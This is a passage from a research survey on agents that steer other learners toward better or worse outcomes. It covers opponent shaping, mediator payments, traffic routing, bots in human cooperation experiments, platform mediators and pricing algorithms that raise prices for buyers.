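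The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with a model from another family, Olmo 3, failed. Training also requires the other agent's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend capital to reduce climate risk, which benefits every company. With more than two players, the formula replaces the single *B*ₜ with the sum of the other players' advantages.

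Agents trained this way produced more total wealth than agents trained by standard reinforcement learning, even when the standard agents received extra rewards for climate scores. The first group reached the same final climate risk with less spending, because its agents spent when the risk was rising and shared the cost. Agents trained on the sum of all rewards failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, probably because the effect of one agent's actions is hard to isolate in a large total.

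Duque and colleagues also suggest how the cooperation could arise without reciprocity. Early in training, an agent's estimate of the return it can expect lags behind its improving policy, so its recent actions look better than average. The sum in the formula is then positive, so every agent's training favours actions that help the others.

The study gives limited guidance for actual investment policy. The researchers had to multiply the effectiveness of climate spending by 70 before private and common interests conflicted in the simulator. All the agents in a run also used the same method, so the results don't show what a single agent using it could achieve among selfish agents.

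### Counterparts that adapt within a conversation

A language model can adapt without any change to its parameters, because it responds to what happened earlier in the same conversation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this kind of adaptation is enough to make an agent open to shaping. They trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next in a record of play, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed policies, without being told which kind of opponent it faced.

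To do well, an agent had to work out its opponent's policy during the game and adapt to it. When the researchers froze an agent that had learned to do this and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned extortion. Two extortionate agents then trained against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents also learned to cooperate in the full experiment with mixed opponents. They ended up defecting if they knew their opponent's identity from the start, or if they trained only against another learner.

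The fixed extortionate policies of the previous section end up defecting when they meet, but here both agents adapt during the game, so each can gain by giving way. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) takes a related approach, in which the leader calculates how its actions will change observers' beliefs and chooses them accordingly.

A designer can't infer from a model's size how well it will respond to a counterpart that learns. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) had language models play a hiding game against an opponent that reasons about how another agent learns. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter version both as seeker (−13.0 versus −4.9) and as hider (−16.1 versus −11.1). More reasoning effort brought no consistent gain. The runs also differed in prompts and budgets, so they don't show that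 larger models are worse.

### Steering by payments

An outsider can steer learners by paying them, without playing the game. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies a mediator that pays no-regret learners according to what they do, aiming to bring them to a particular equilibrium without spending much.

In the stag hunt from the start of the report, hunting the stag together is worth 2 to each hunter, hunting a hare is worth 1, and hunting the stag alone is worth 0. Suppose the mediator pays 1.1 to anyone who hunts the stag alone. Hunting the stag is then worth at least 0.1 more than hunting a hare, whatever the other hunter does. If each hunter's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, each hunts hares at most 1,000 times. One hunter is therefore alone with the stag in at most 2,000 rounds, so the mediator spends at most 2,200,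 or 0.22 per round. Over a million rounds, with regret of at most 1,000, the limit falls to 0.022 per round. As the number of rounds grows, the limit on total spending keeps rising, but the limit per round falls towards zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every length of game. The stag hunt suggests why. With a budget of 100, one hunter could chase the stag alone and collect 1.1 per round while the other hunts hares. After about 90 rounds the mediator has no money left to offer, and both can hunt hares for the rest of the game. Their regret from the early rounds is fixed, so it becomes negligible per round as the game goes on, and they are still no-regret learners.

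In some games, the intended action is only tied for best at the target equilibrium, so the mediator has to pay a small bonus *ε* even when every player takes that action. Reducing the bonus saves money but lets players deviate more often. With regret of about √*T* over *T* rounds, they deviate in roughly √*T*/*ε* rounds, so the average payment is on the order of *ε* + 1/(*ε*√*T*). This is smallest when *ε* = *T*^(−1/4), which matches the rate that Zhang and colleagues prove for games with simultaneous moves.

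Games with several moves are harder if the mediator sees only what happened and not what the players would have done in other situations. No fixed cap on the payment per round works for all such games. If the cap can rise slowly with the number of rounds, *T*, the average payment still shrinks to zero, but slowly, in proportion to 1 over the eighth root of *T*.

This mediator knows the players' payoffs. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) removes that requirement. Its mediator knows the rules of the game and its own objective, but sees only outcomes. During the game, it uses payments to learn how much the players prefer one action to another, computes the correlated equilibrium that is best for its objective, and steers the players towards it. Learning the strength of these preferences to within *ε* takes roughly 1/*ε*² rounds.

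The average payment again falls with the eighth root of *T*, apart from logarithmic factors. If we ignore constants, bringing it down to 0.1 takes 100 million rounds when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The proof also assumes that players learn separately for each context, a label that the mediator shows them before a round. A player therefore has to resume its earlier learning whenever a label returns, which software could do but few people would.

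In the stag hunt, a leader who is one of the hunters can steer the other without payments, by hunting the stag every time. A counterpart with regret of at most 100 will then hunt hares at most 100 times. The mediator controls neither hunter, so it has to make hunting the stag worthwhile for each of them even when the other stays away.

Payments can achieve outcomes that an agent's conduct alone can't. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. No conduct will keep a no-regret learner cooperating if the learner compares only single moves. Paying it slightly more than 2 for each round of mutual cooperation could, but the payments would have to continue at that level because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the single round. When the target outcome is already an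 equilibrium, payments are needed mainly while the players are learning.

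## One designed agent among many counterparts

A leader with one counterpart can't do worse by committing to a mixed policy, except in games with ties. Von Stengel and Zamir show that this guarantee fails with two or more counterparts, because a fixed policy can help them coordinate.

Suppose a guard can watch one of two warehouses each night. Two thieves succeed only if both go to the same warehouse and the guard is at the other one. If all three choose at the same time, the thieves can't settle on a warehouse, because the guard would then watch it. The best equilibrium for the thieves is for everyone to pick a warehouse by coin toss, and they succeed a quarter of the time. If the guard instead publicly commits to the coin toss, the thieves can both go to the first warehouse every night, knowing that the guard won't react, and they succeed half the time. Committing to any other probability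 is worse for the guard, because the thieves can choose the warehouse that the guard watches less.

With one counterpart, the designer has to worry about several possible responses only when there are ties. With several counterparts, each one also responds to the others, so the leader's policy leaves them with a game of their own, which can have several equilibria. The design problem becomes:

choose *p* to maximise *W*(*p*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), where each *r*ᵢ is a best response to *p* and to the other responses.

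Once the guard has committed to the coin toss, the thieves can both go to the first warehouse, both go to the second, or each toss a coin. If both go to the same warehouse, a thief who goes to the other one alone loses the entire 50% chance of success. Both of these equilibria have a large margin, so the designer can't use the margin to predict which one will occur.

A leader can rule out a bad equilibrium if its commitment makes the intended response best for each counterpart whatever the other counterparts do. Suppose the earlier stag hunt has three hunters, and any two can catch the stag. If the leader commits to hunting it, each of the others gets 2 by joining and only 1 from a hare, so all three hunt the stag. If catching it takes all three, the leader's commitment leaves the other two with an ordinary stag hunt, and they may both hunt hares, which leaves the leader with nothing. To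 be sure of the stag, the designer would have to control two hunters. In larger groups, the designer needs to know what share of the players it must control.

### Steering part of the traffic

In a classic example from the economist Arthur Pigou, drivers can take two roads to the same town. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of all drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so selfish drivers all take it, and each spends an hour. If half of them took the wide road, they would still spend an hour, but the other half would spend only 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible for any split.

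Suppose a designer controls 20% of the cars, perhaps a fleet of automated taxis, and sends them all down the wide road. The other 80% take the narrow road, and each has a travel time of 0.8. The average travel time is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, so controlling a fifth of the traffic achieves 64% of the possible improvement.

Steering doesn't benefit the steered cars, whose cost is still 1. Their passengers could save almost 0.2 by switching to a company that uses the narrow road, so the fleet may lose customers and, with them, its influence on traffic. If each driver on the narrow road paid 0.04 to compensate the steered cars, everyone's cost would be 0.84, but an authority would have to collect the money. A designer whose welfare criterion is the cost to the worst-off driver gains nothing by steering, because the narrow road's cost falls below 1 only if somebody takes the wide road, where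 the cost is 1.

Tim Roughgarden's strategy for such problems is called "largest latency first". The leader works out the best routing for all the traffic and ranks the roads by how slow they are in it. It then fills the slowest road to its level in that routing, then the next slowest, until it runs out of controlled cars. Selfish drivers avoid slow roads, so the leader sends its own cars there. A simpler strategy, SCALE, spreads the controlled cars over the roads in the same proportions as the best routing. In Pigou's example, SCALE puts half of the controlled cars on each road, and the average travel time is 0.91.

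*Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) reviews the guarantees for these strategies. Roughgarden proved that when the roads run in parallel between two points and the leader controls a share *α* of the traffic, largest latency first keeps total delay to at most 1/*α* times the minimum, however steeply delays rise with traffic. If delays rise linearly, the limit is 4/(3 + *α*) times the minimum. At *α* = 0.2 these limits are 5 and 1.25, and the ratio in Pigou's example is 1.12.

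A limit of five times the optimum is an improvement, because without a leader there is no limit when delays can rise steeply. Suppose the delay on the narrow road is *x*¹⁰ instead of *x*, so that it stays close to zero until the road is nearly full.

| | Narrow road costs *x* | Narrow road costs *x*¹⁰ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost if all drivers are selfish | 1 | 1 |
| Average cost if the leader steers 20% | 0.84 | 0.286 |
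| Lowest possible average cost | 0.75 | 0.285 |
| Cost to a steered driver | 1 | 1 |
| Cost to any other driver | 0.8 | 0.107 |

Steering a fifth of the cars now achieves nearly all of the possible improvement, but those cars take more than nine times as long as the others.

Controlling a small share of the traffic doesn't always help. Suppose the narrow road again has a delay of *x* and the wide road has a delay of 0.8. Selfish drivers then split 80 to 20 between the narrow and the wide road, and everyone's delay is 0.8. If the leader controls 15% of drivers and sends them down the wide road, most of the selfish drivers who were using it move to the narrow road, and everyone's delay is still 0.8. The leader has an effect only if it controls more than 20%. With 30%, the average delay falls to 0.73, and the optimum is 0.64. Yogeshwer Sharma and David Williamson studied how to find this minimum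 share for parallel roads with linear delays.

The guarantee does not hold on general road networks. Bonifaci and colleagues construct networks in which no strategy for the leader keeps the total delay within any fixed multiple of the optimum, unless the leader controls all the traffic. In the version with many origins and destinations, the selfish drivers on each route have a reason to take a path that delays others. The leader can't control every driver on every route, so the total delay grows with the number of routes.

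They also offer a more useful comparison for such networks. A leader can compute a strategy that keeps total travel time no higher than it would be if 1 + √(1 − *α*) times as many drivers were routed perfectly. This factor is 2 without any control, 1.89 at *α* = 0.2 and 1.32 at *α* = 0.9. In one common model of congestion, a leader who controls 20% of the traffic would therefore do at least as well as perfect routing on the original network if every link had 89% more capacity.

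Bonifaci and colleagues' negative result also applies if the non-selfish drivers are altruists who choose their own routes. They contrast this with a result by Po-An Chen and David Kempe, in which every driver gives some weight *β* to the average delay of all drivers. The average delay is then at most 1/*β* times the optimum on any network, for a broad class of delay functions. So in the worst case, a little altruism in every driver can limit delay more than complete control of most of the traffic.

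Engineers have tested a related way of influencing drivers on real cars, by controlling speeds instead of routes. In dense traffic, drivers tend to brake harder than the car in front, so a small disturbance can grow into a wave of stopped cars. In a 2018 paper, Raphael Stern and colleagues reported that such waves appeared without any obstacle when more than 20 cars drove around a circular track. One automated car, less than 5% of the traffic, damped the waves by driving more steadily, and total fuel use fell by up to 40%. Here the automated car shares the benefit, since it also avoids stopping and starting.

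A single-lane ring is an easy case because nobody can cut into the gap that the automated car leaves. The evidence from real motorways is more limited. In *jam-absorption driving*, a car approaching a stop-and-go wave slows down early and keeps a gap so that the wave dies out. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) reports observations suggesting that this can work without setting off new waves. But in one case where a police car did it, there are no data on the traffic behind the car, where the benefit should appear. The review also describes a field experiment with 100 connected automated cars as evidence that large-scale intervention is feasible, although it took a lot of money and work.

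### Advice that only some people follow

A designer could advise drivers instead of controlling cars. In Pigou's example this wouldn't work for long, because anyone who follows the advice to take the wide road would do better by ignoring it. Advice is more promising when a good equilibrium exists and people are stuck in a bad one.

Balcan, Blum and Mansour, in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, model such a campaign in four steps:

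1. The adviser proposes an action to every player.
2. Each player independently follows the proposal with probability *α*.
3. The other players settle into an equilibrium among themselves, given what the followers are doing. It may be the worst one.
4. The campaign ends, and everyone switches to better actions until nobody can gain by switching alone.

So the adviser can't choose who listens, and in the end everyone acts selfishly. The results differ sharply between games.

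In a cost-sharing game, people who use the same thing split its cost. Suppose 100 commuters can each drive for 1 or share a bus service that costs 10 in total. If everyone takes the bus, each pays 0.1. Everyone driving is also an equilibrium, because a single person who switched to the bus would pay 10. If a campaign persuades five people to take the bus, they pay 2 each, nobody joins them, and they go back to driving when the campaign ends. If it persuades ten, an eleventh rider pays only 0.91, and soon everyone takes the bus.

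A campaign can therefore fail, but only when there is relatively little to gain. It fails here if the number of followers, about 100*α*, is below the cost of the bus. If everyone drives, the total cost is 100, so a failed campaign leaves the total at no more than about 1/*α* times the cost of the bus. Balcan and colleagues prove a similar limit for all fair cost-sharing games with *n* players. The expected final cost is at most on the order of (log *n*)/*α* times the optimum, whereas the worst equilibrium can cost *n* times the optimum.

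The factor 1/*α* comes from the first three steps and the logarithm from the fourth. Every selfish switch in these games lowers a quantity called the potential, which is at least the total cost and at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* times the total cost. After the campaign, selfish switching can therefore raise the total cost by at most that factor, which is 5.2 for 100 players.

Other games have a tipping point. Suppose people in two offices each want to use the same file format as most of their contacts. Everyone has 100 contacts in their own office and 40 in the other, and the offices use different formats, so nobody wants to switch alone. If a campaign persuades a share *α* of the second office to adopt the first office's format, a colleague there has 40 + 100*α* contacts using that format and 100 − 100*α* using the old one. The whole office switches if *α* is above 0.3. Otherwise, those who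 were persuaded eventually switch back. If each person has only two contacts in the other office, the threshold rises to 0.49. For games of this type in which everyone has enough contacts, Balcan and colleagues prove that persuading any share above one half leads to an outcome within a constant factor of the optimum, while persuading any share below one half may achieve almost nothing.

In a third group of games, advice can fail even when nearly every agent follows it. Suppose two computing jobs are on separate machines, and each would take an hour where it is but one minute on the other's machine. A job finishes only when everything on its machine is done. If one job moves alone, it has to wait for the other and finishes after 61 minutes instead of 60, so neither moves. If there are many such machines and all but two jobs follow the advice, those two can stay on their slow machines. A designer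 should identify such pairs and move both jobs at once, because a general campaign may miss them.

Real people don't divide neatly into those who follow advice and those who don't. In *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy* (2013), Balcan and colleagues let every player alternate between following the advice and acting selfishly. In one version, players commit to whichever worked better after a trial period. In the other, they gradually shift towards it. In cost-sharing games with enough players of each type, both versions still reach low-cost states with high probability. Balcan and colleagues also prove that without advice, players who learn only from the costs they observe can't reliably find a low-cost state of a cost-sharing game in a reasonable number of steps.

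### Software agents in groups of people

People in experiments don't always respond as these models assume. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether a few simple bots could help groups out of a bad equilibrium. Each person in a network of 20 chose one of three colours and could see only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to make every person's colour differ from their neighbours', and everyone earned more if the group finished sooner.

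A group can get stuck even if everyone is doing their best. If a person's three neighbours are green, orange and purple, that person has a conflict whatever they choose. The conflict ends only if a neighbour changes colour, and the neighbour may have no reason to. The researchers suspected that occasional random choices would help, so in some groups they replaced three of the 20 people with bots. The bots chose a random colour 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, and otherwise the colour that conflicted with the fewest neighbours. They occupied the best-connected positions, the least-connected ones or random ones.

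In all, 4,000 people took part in 230 sessions. Groups without bots solved the problem in 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots with 10% noise held the best-connected positions, groups solved it in 17 of 20 sessions, and the median time fell to 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of noise and position made a significant difference.

The result warrants some caution because it was the only success in nine comparisons. The reported *p*-value of 0.015 would rise to about 0.13 under the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons. But a single test of all the conditions together gave *p* = 0.024, and the effect was similar in a further experiment with 340 people who knew they were playing with bots.

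The data on how people behaved make the result more plausible. Bots without noise made the people around them less likely to experiment, so conflicts that nobody could resolve alone lasted longer. Bots with 30% noise unsettled the whole network. Bots with 10% noise made well-connected people more willing to try other colours and people at the edge of the network less likely to change theirs, which resolved conflicts even between people who had no link to a bot. These bots helped about as much as three players whose colours the researchers had fixed in advance to match a known solution, even though the bots saw only their neighbours. People were less satisfied with the other players when the bots were noisier.

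Everyone in that experiment wanted the same outcome. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis instead studied a public-goods game, in which each player can gain by letting others contribute. The 1,024 participants played in 64 networks, some of which had bots that intervened in who was connected to whom. In the networks with this intervention, cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end.

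McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an AI system, which they call a social planner, to arrange such connections. They trained it on simulated players whose behaviour they had fitted to data from earlier human groups. Groups of 16 people then played 15 rounds for real money. In each round, a player who cooperated paid 0.05 for every neighbour, and each neighbour received 0.10. The planner then recommended making or breaking links, and players could accept or refuse.

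Across the four main conditions, groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%.

| Who recommends links | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (fixed network) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| A rule that separates cooperators from defectors | 11 | 61.2% |
| The trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The planner almost always recommended links between cooperators and always recommended breaking links between defectors. Early in the game it also connected defectors to cooperators, but later it recommended fewer such links and broke more of them. Most defectors therefore ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

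McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this pattern. It recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule worked about as well as the neural network. The researchers also used two other planners to test whether having many links was enough. One matched the trained planner's number of links but ignored how people behaved, and the other created as many links as possible. Cooperation fell under both, so the gain depends on who is connected to whom.

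Cooperation rose in groups with the trained planner, even though defectors there never earned less than cooperators on average. A defector gets 0.10 from each cooperating neighbour, while a cooperator among cooperators keeps only 0.05 per neighbour and so needs twice as many neighbours to earn the same. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity also influenced the players. A designer who assumed that people maximise their earnings would have rejected this policy. However, counterparts that care only about money, such as many software agents, might exploit it.

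*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) uses the same approach to train a planner that allocates shared resources in each part of a network. It then condenses what the planner learned into readable rules based on the state of the resource and each player's number of connections. The players are simulated and adopt one another's strategies according to a fixed formula, so the study doesn't test whether people would respond the same way.

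### Mediators

A designed agent can also offer to act for the other players. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied mediators that play on behalf of anyone who delegates to them. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by playing directly. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting, which is the best move. Delegating is therefore never worse than playing directly.

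With more players, the mediator's policy has to specify how many must delegate. Suppose ten firms can each contribute 1 to a shared project, and every contribution is worth 0.5 to each firm. If all contribute, each gains 4. A mediator that contributes on behalf of anyone who delegates will attract nobody, because a firm gets back only half its own contribution. If the mediator contributes only when all ten delegate, delegating is safe again, but a single refusal or technical fault stops the project. If it requires only eight, there is an equilibrium in which exactly eight delegate and gain 3 each, while the other two contribute nothing and gain 4 each. The total is then 32 instead of 40, and firms may compete to be among the two that stay out.

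Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, move mediation earlier, to when companies choose which AI agents to deploy. Their mediators restrict the choice of agents, pay for certain choices, recommend choices or control what companies know, but don't play on anyone's behalf.

In one example, two companies choose agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive or a cheap model, and the second company can add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. In equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second company uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. If both used expensive models without the tool, the first company would get 3.91 and the second 4.23. If a platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the first company gets 4.62 and the second 3.85. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47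 but leaves the second company slightly worse off.

A mediator's recommendations can help when there are several equilibria. Suppose two companies must choose the same message format for their agents. One format gives them payoffs of 5 and 3, the other gives them 3 and 5, and a mismatch gives each of them −2. In the equilibrium where each company randomises independently, each gets about 0.92 on average. If a mediator instead tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both, each gets 4 on average by following the recommendation, and neither gains by ignoring it if the other follows it.

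Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply their idea to recorded bargaining between language models. They use the average payoffs for every pairing of 13 models to define a game in which two users each choose a model. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium has a total payoff of about 0.073. A platform that limits both users to Google's Gemini models, excluding one old version, raises the total by 11%. Allowing the old version too would add a second equilibrium, in which both users choose it and the total is lower than with no restriction.

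In a calculation on existing data, with no users taking part, a platform that recommends pairs of models and gives users vouchers when both follow the recommendation raises the total payoff by almost 30%. The vouchers cost about 0.007 on average, roughly a third of the gain. The calculation assumes that both users know the whole payoff table and choose accordingly, and newer models have since replaced the ones it covers. A platform would have to measure the payoffs again whenever a new model became available, because one extra option can create a new equilibrium.

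## When the designer's idea of a good outcome is wrong

The methods so far find the policy that scores best on a given welfare criterion *W*. If *W* is wrong, a better method does more harm, because the leader gets its counterparts to act on the mistake too. *W* may give the parties the wrong weights, leave out people the outcome affects, or rest on mistaken beliefs about what others value. It may also rely on a proxy for welfare, such as sales or punctuality, that stops tracking welfare once someone tries hard to raise the proxy.

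### Wrong weights

In the quality game, the seller gives good service with probability *g*. As long as customers buy, the seller averages 3 − *g* and the customer 2*g*. Suppose the designer gives the seller's payoff a weight of *w* and the customer's a weight of 1 − *w*. Then

*W* = *w*(3 − *g*) + (1 − *w*)2*g* = 3*w* + (2 − 3*w*)*g*.

If *w* is below 2/3, *W* rises with *g*, so the best policy is to give good service every time. If *w* is above 2/3, *W* falls with *g*, so the best policy is the lowest *g* at which customers still buy, which is one half. As *w* passes 2/3, the best policy jumps from *g* = 1 to *g* = 1/2, and the customer's average payoff drops from 2 to 1, which is what it would get by not buying.

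The designer's own score for the best policy barely changes across the jump, rising from 2 when *w* is 0.65 to 2.05 when *w* is 0.7. A weight of 2/3 counts the seller's payoff twice as heavily as the customer's. A designer who gives both equal weight ends up with the same policy as one who sets *w* above 2/3 if they underestimate the customer's payoffs by more than half.

The jump comes from adding the payoffs. If the designer multiplies them instead, using the weights as exponents, the best policy for *w* between 2/3 and 5/6 is *g* = 3(1 − *w*). At *w* = 0.7, the seller gives good service 90% of the time, and the customer gets 1.8 instead of 1. With multiplication, the best policy also stays the same if one side reports all its gains at ten times their true size. But it does depend on each side's worst possible payoff, which a counterpart could also misreport.

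A small change in the weight a platform gives firms can also make its choice jump. In the market that Bizzotto and colleagues analyse, firms get 0.4 and buyers get 0.5 if the leading firm can commit to any quantity, while firms get 0.15 and buyers get 1.125 if it must choose from the coarse list of commitments. A platform choosing between these arrangements would switch to the first, which is worse for buyers, once it gave firms more than 71% of the weight.

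### People outside the count

Suppose good service in the quality game depends on a noisy generator, and each sale with good service reduces a neighbour's payoff by *h*. The neighbour isn't a player and can't respond. The table gives the total payoff for all three people.

| Cost to the neighbour | Always good service | Good service half the time | No commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
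| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

A designer who counts only the seller and the customer always chooses the policy in the second column. When *h* is above 2, that policy does net harm. If the seller had been unable to commit, the customer would have stayed away and the neighbour would not have been harmed. When *h* is above 1, the selfish seller, who gives good service only half the time, does less damage than the benevolent one.

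The seller and the customer are unlikely to tell the designer about this, because each gets 2 instead of 1 and so has no reason to complain.

### Mistaken beliefs and poor stand-ins

A counterpart can respond as the designer expects even when the designer is wrong about what the counterpart values. Suppose some customers hardly notice the quality of the service, so that bad service is worth 1.2 to them, good service 1.3 and not buying 1. A seller that always gives them good service produces a total of 3.3, while bad service would produce 4.2. These customers buy either way, so the seller can't detect the mistake from its sales record, and a larger margin wouldn't help. The seller could find out by also offering bad service at a discount of 0.5. These customers would switch to it, both they and the seller would gain, and everyone else would stay with good service.

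Wrong beliefs about demand can also hurt buyers. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) argues that when sellers estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the price that looks best, prices can end up above the competitive level even if no seller intends it. The paper checks this result in a demand model calibrated to the US rental market.

Stand-ins for the real goal fail for a different reason. Counterparts respond to whatever the leader rewards. Suppose a purchasing agent pays a bonus of 6 for each on-time delivery. A supplier that promises delivery in ten days and always takes twelve can either speed up, at a cost of 5 per order, or start promising twelve days. Speeding up would net it 1 and changing the promise would net it 6, so it changes the promise. The agent's records now show every delivery as on time, but the parts arrive no sooner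 and each order costs 6 more.

### What pricing algorithms do to buyers

Pricing software can suit all the sellers in a market and harm their customers, who are outside the game. A shop that automates its prices commits itself to a rule, and its rivals respond to that rule. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied the five largest online sellers of allergy medicine. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. For the same products, the daily seller charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly sellers charged about 30% more.

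In Brown and MacKay's model, slow sellers know that a fast seller will react to any price they set, so they gain less by cutting prices. Their 2021 draft estimates that average prices are 5% higher, profits 10% higher and buyers' gain 4% lower than if all five sellers set prices simultaneously.

The effect can be much larger if the fast seller also keeps to its rule for a long time. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, give an example with two sellers who would each charge 1 if they set prices simultaneously. One adopts an algorithm that reacts instantly, charging 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15 and otherwise setting whatever price is most profitable in the short run. The rival earns 0.76 by charging 2.15, and its best alternative, charging 1.14, earns the same. It therefore has no reason to move away from 2.15, and the algorithm's owner could give it a positive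 reason to stay by asking for slightly less.

| | Seller with the algorithm | Rival | Buyers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous pricing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Cartel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Algorithm that steers the rival | 1.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 2.94 |

The first two columns show profits, and the buyers' gain is calculated from the demand model. The rival does slightly better than it would without steering, so a designer who checked only the two players would find nothing wrong. But buyers lose more than half of their gain and are worse off than under a cartel.

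This result requires both speed and commitment. With only one of them, neither price rises by more than 14%. But the rival doesn't need to know much. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, a rival that learns its prices by a simple rule quickly ends up at the same outcome.

A leader that maximised the two sellers' combined profits, instead of only its own, still wouldn't help the buyers, because it would aim for the cartel prices. Instantly matching a rival's price also leads to the cartel price, because that is then the only equilibrium. Price matching is closely related to tit-for-tat, which looked like a good policy when only the two players mattered.

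These algorithms work by punishing the rival for charging less, so a regulator might try to ban such threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a ban wouldn't be enough to keep prices low. Suppose buyers pay at most 1, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. One seller uses a no-regret learner to set its price. The other tosses a coin each round and charges either 1 or 0.49, whatever the learner does. The learner could charge 0.48 and sell every time, or charge 0.99 and sell half the time for an average of 0.495, so it settles on 0.99. Buyers then pay 0.74 on average, although competition would normally push the price close to zero. The coin-tossing seller earns about 0.245 per round. If it charged a steady price instead, the learner would undercut it and it would earn almost nothing.

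Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if one seller uses any no-regret learner and the other earns at least as much as it would with random prices, both get a fixed share of the monopoly revenue. The share they can prove is small, but their calculations suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. A no-swap-regret learner, which protects its owner from exploitation, doesn't protect buyers from these high prices, though earlier work they cite shows that prices become competitive if both sellers use one.

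Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether one seller can do this alone. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations with a single local competitor. Margins rose where both stations switched to pricing software, but not where only one did. Brown and MacKay cite another petrol study, of a legal settlement that stopped one retailer from reacting quickly to its rivals. That study found that differences in pricing speed raise prices.

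Experiments show that small interventions can push prices up. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) analysed 966 participants who built pricing rules on a dashboard like those that online sellers use. Each rule ran for 50 periods against another participant's rule, with prices from 2 to 10. Some participants saw a warning about price wars. Others saw the warning and also got a button that filled in tit-for-tat with a starting price of 10. Everyone could still build any rule they liked.

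The researchers then matched these rules against rules from people who had seen neither feature. The average price was 3.23 without the features, 3.56 with the warning and 3.86 with the button. Access to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. In 15 pairings where language models in reasoning mode designed both sellers' rules, the average price was 5.20. These models mostly chose tit-for-tat with a high starting price.

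Buyers in this experiment always take one unit, so a higher price only moves money from them to the sellers and leaves the sum of everyone's payoffs unchanged. A designer who counts the buyers but judges outcomes by this sum would therefore see no harm in the highest price.

How a seller sets up its language model can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares different setups in simulations. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose one price per period could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that periodically chose a distribution of prices, based on summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices. An auditor who examines only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

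High prices aren't inevitable. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that they are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the less patient agent has more to gain by undercutting. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) finds only limited evidence that algorithms raise prices when people can choose whether to use them. Prices were higher at first among participants who could let an algorithm set their prices, but later fell.

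Whether any of this is collusion matters more to a court than to a designer, because buyers pay the high price either way. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes collusion as the narrower case in which several firms' behaviour jointly sustains high prices.

US courts have begun to deal with such software. According to Hillenbrand and colleagues, the Department of Justice alleged that a RealPage program that helps landlords set rents passed on increases in full but dampened decreases. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would require the program to treat both alike. Hillenbrand and colleagues think this requirement may be too narrow, because the features they tested raised prices without favouring increases over decreases. A year later, a federal court approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing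 case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*), though a settlement doesn't establish how much the software raised rents.

### When defensible criteria collide

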